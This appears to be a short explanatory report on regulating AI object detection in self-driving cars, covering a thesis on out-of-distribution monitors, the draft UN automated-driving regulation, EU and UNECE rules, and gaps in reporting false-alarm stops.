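
*Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring* (Chen and Wang, 2025) argues that ISO 21448 is inadequate for the unpredictable behaviour of AI systems. The thesis, supervised by an engineer at Volvo Cars, proposes an OOD monitor for object detection as part of the solution. Chen and Wang tested the monitor only on simulated street scenes and other images, not in a car.

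The new UN regulation on automated driving systems can take effect no earlier than the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved it in June 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) formally notified the countries that are party to the underlying agreement. The draft, numbered 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months.

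Manufacturers will have to provide evidence that their system poses "no unreasonable risk", according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. They will also need audited safety processes, continuous performance monitoring and vehicles that record safety-relevant data. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads safe autonomy research at the University of Warwick, describes the regulation as technology neutral in the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). That implies manufacturers may use OOD detection to meet the requirements but do not have to.

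The EU already has type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) and last consolidated in March 2026. For driver assistance, where a person remains responsible, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) has a chapter on monitoring the system in operation. This means tracking how vehicles perform after sale, which a manufacturer can do without computing an OOD score at each moment.

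Reporting duties may also miss some of the harm caused by false alarms. The draft UN regulation requires a report when a vehicle needs to reach a "mitigated risk condition", such as a safe stop, and fails. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal the engineering standards body submitted during drafting, points out that this requirement does not cover a vehicle that stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. A stop in a motorway lane after a false alarm might therefore not have to be reported under this requirement.
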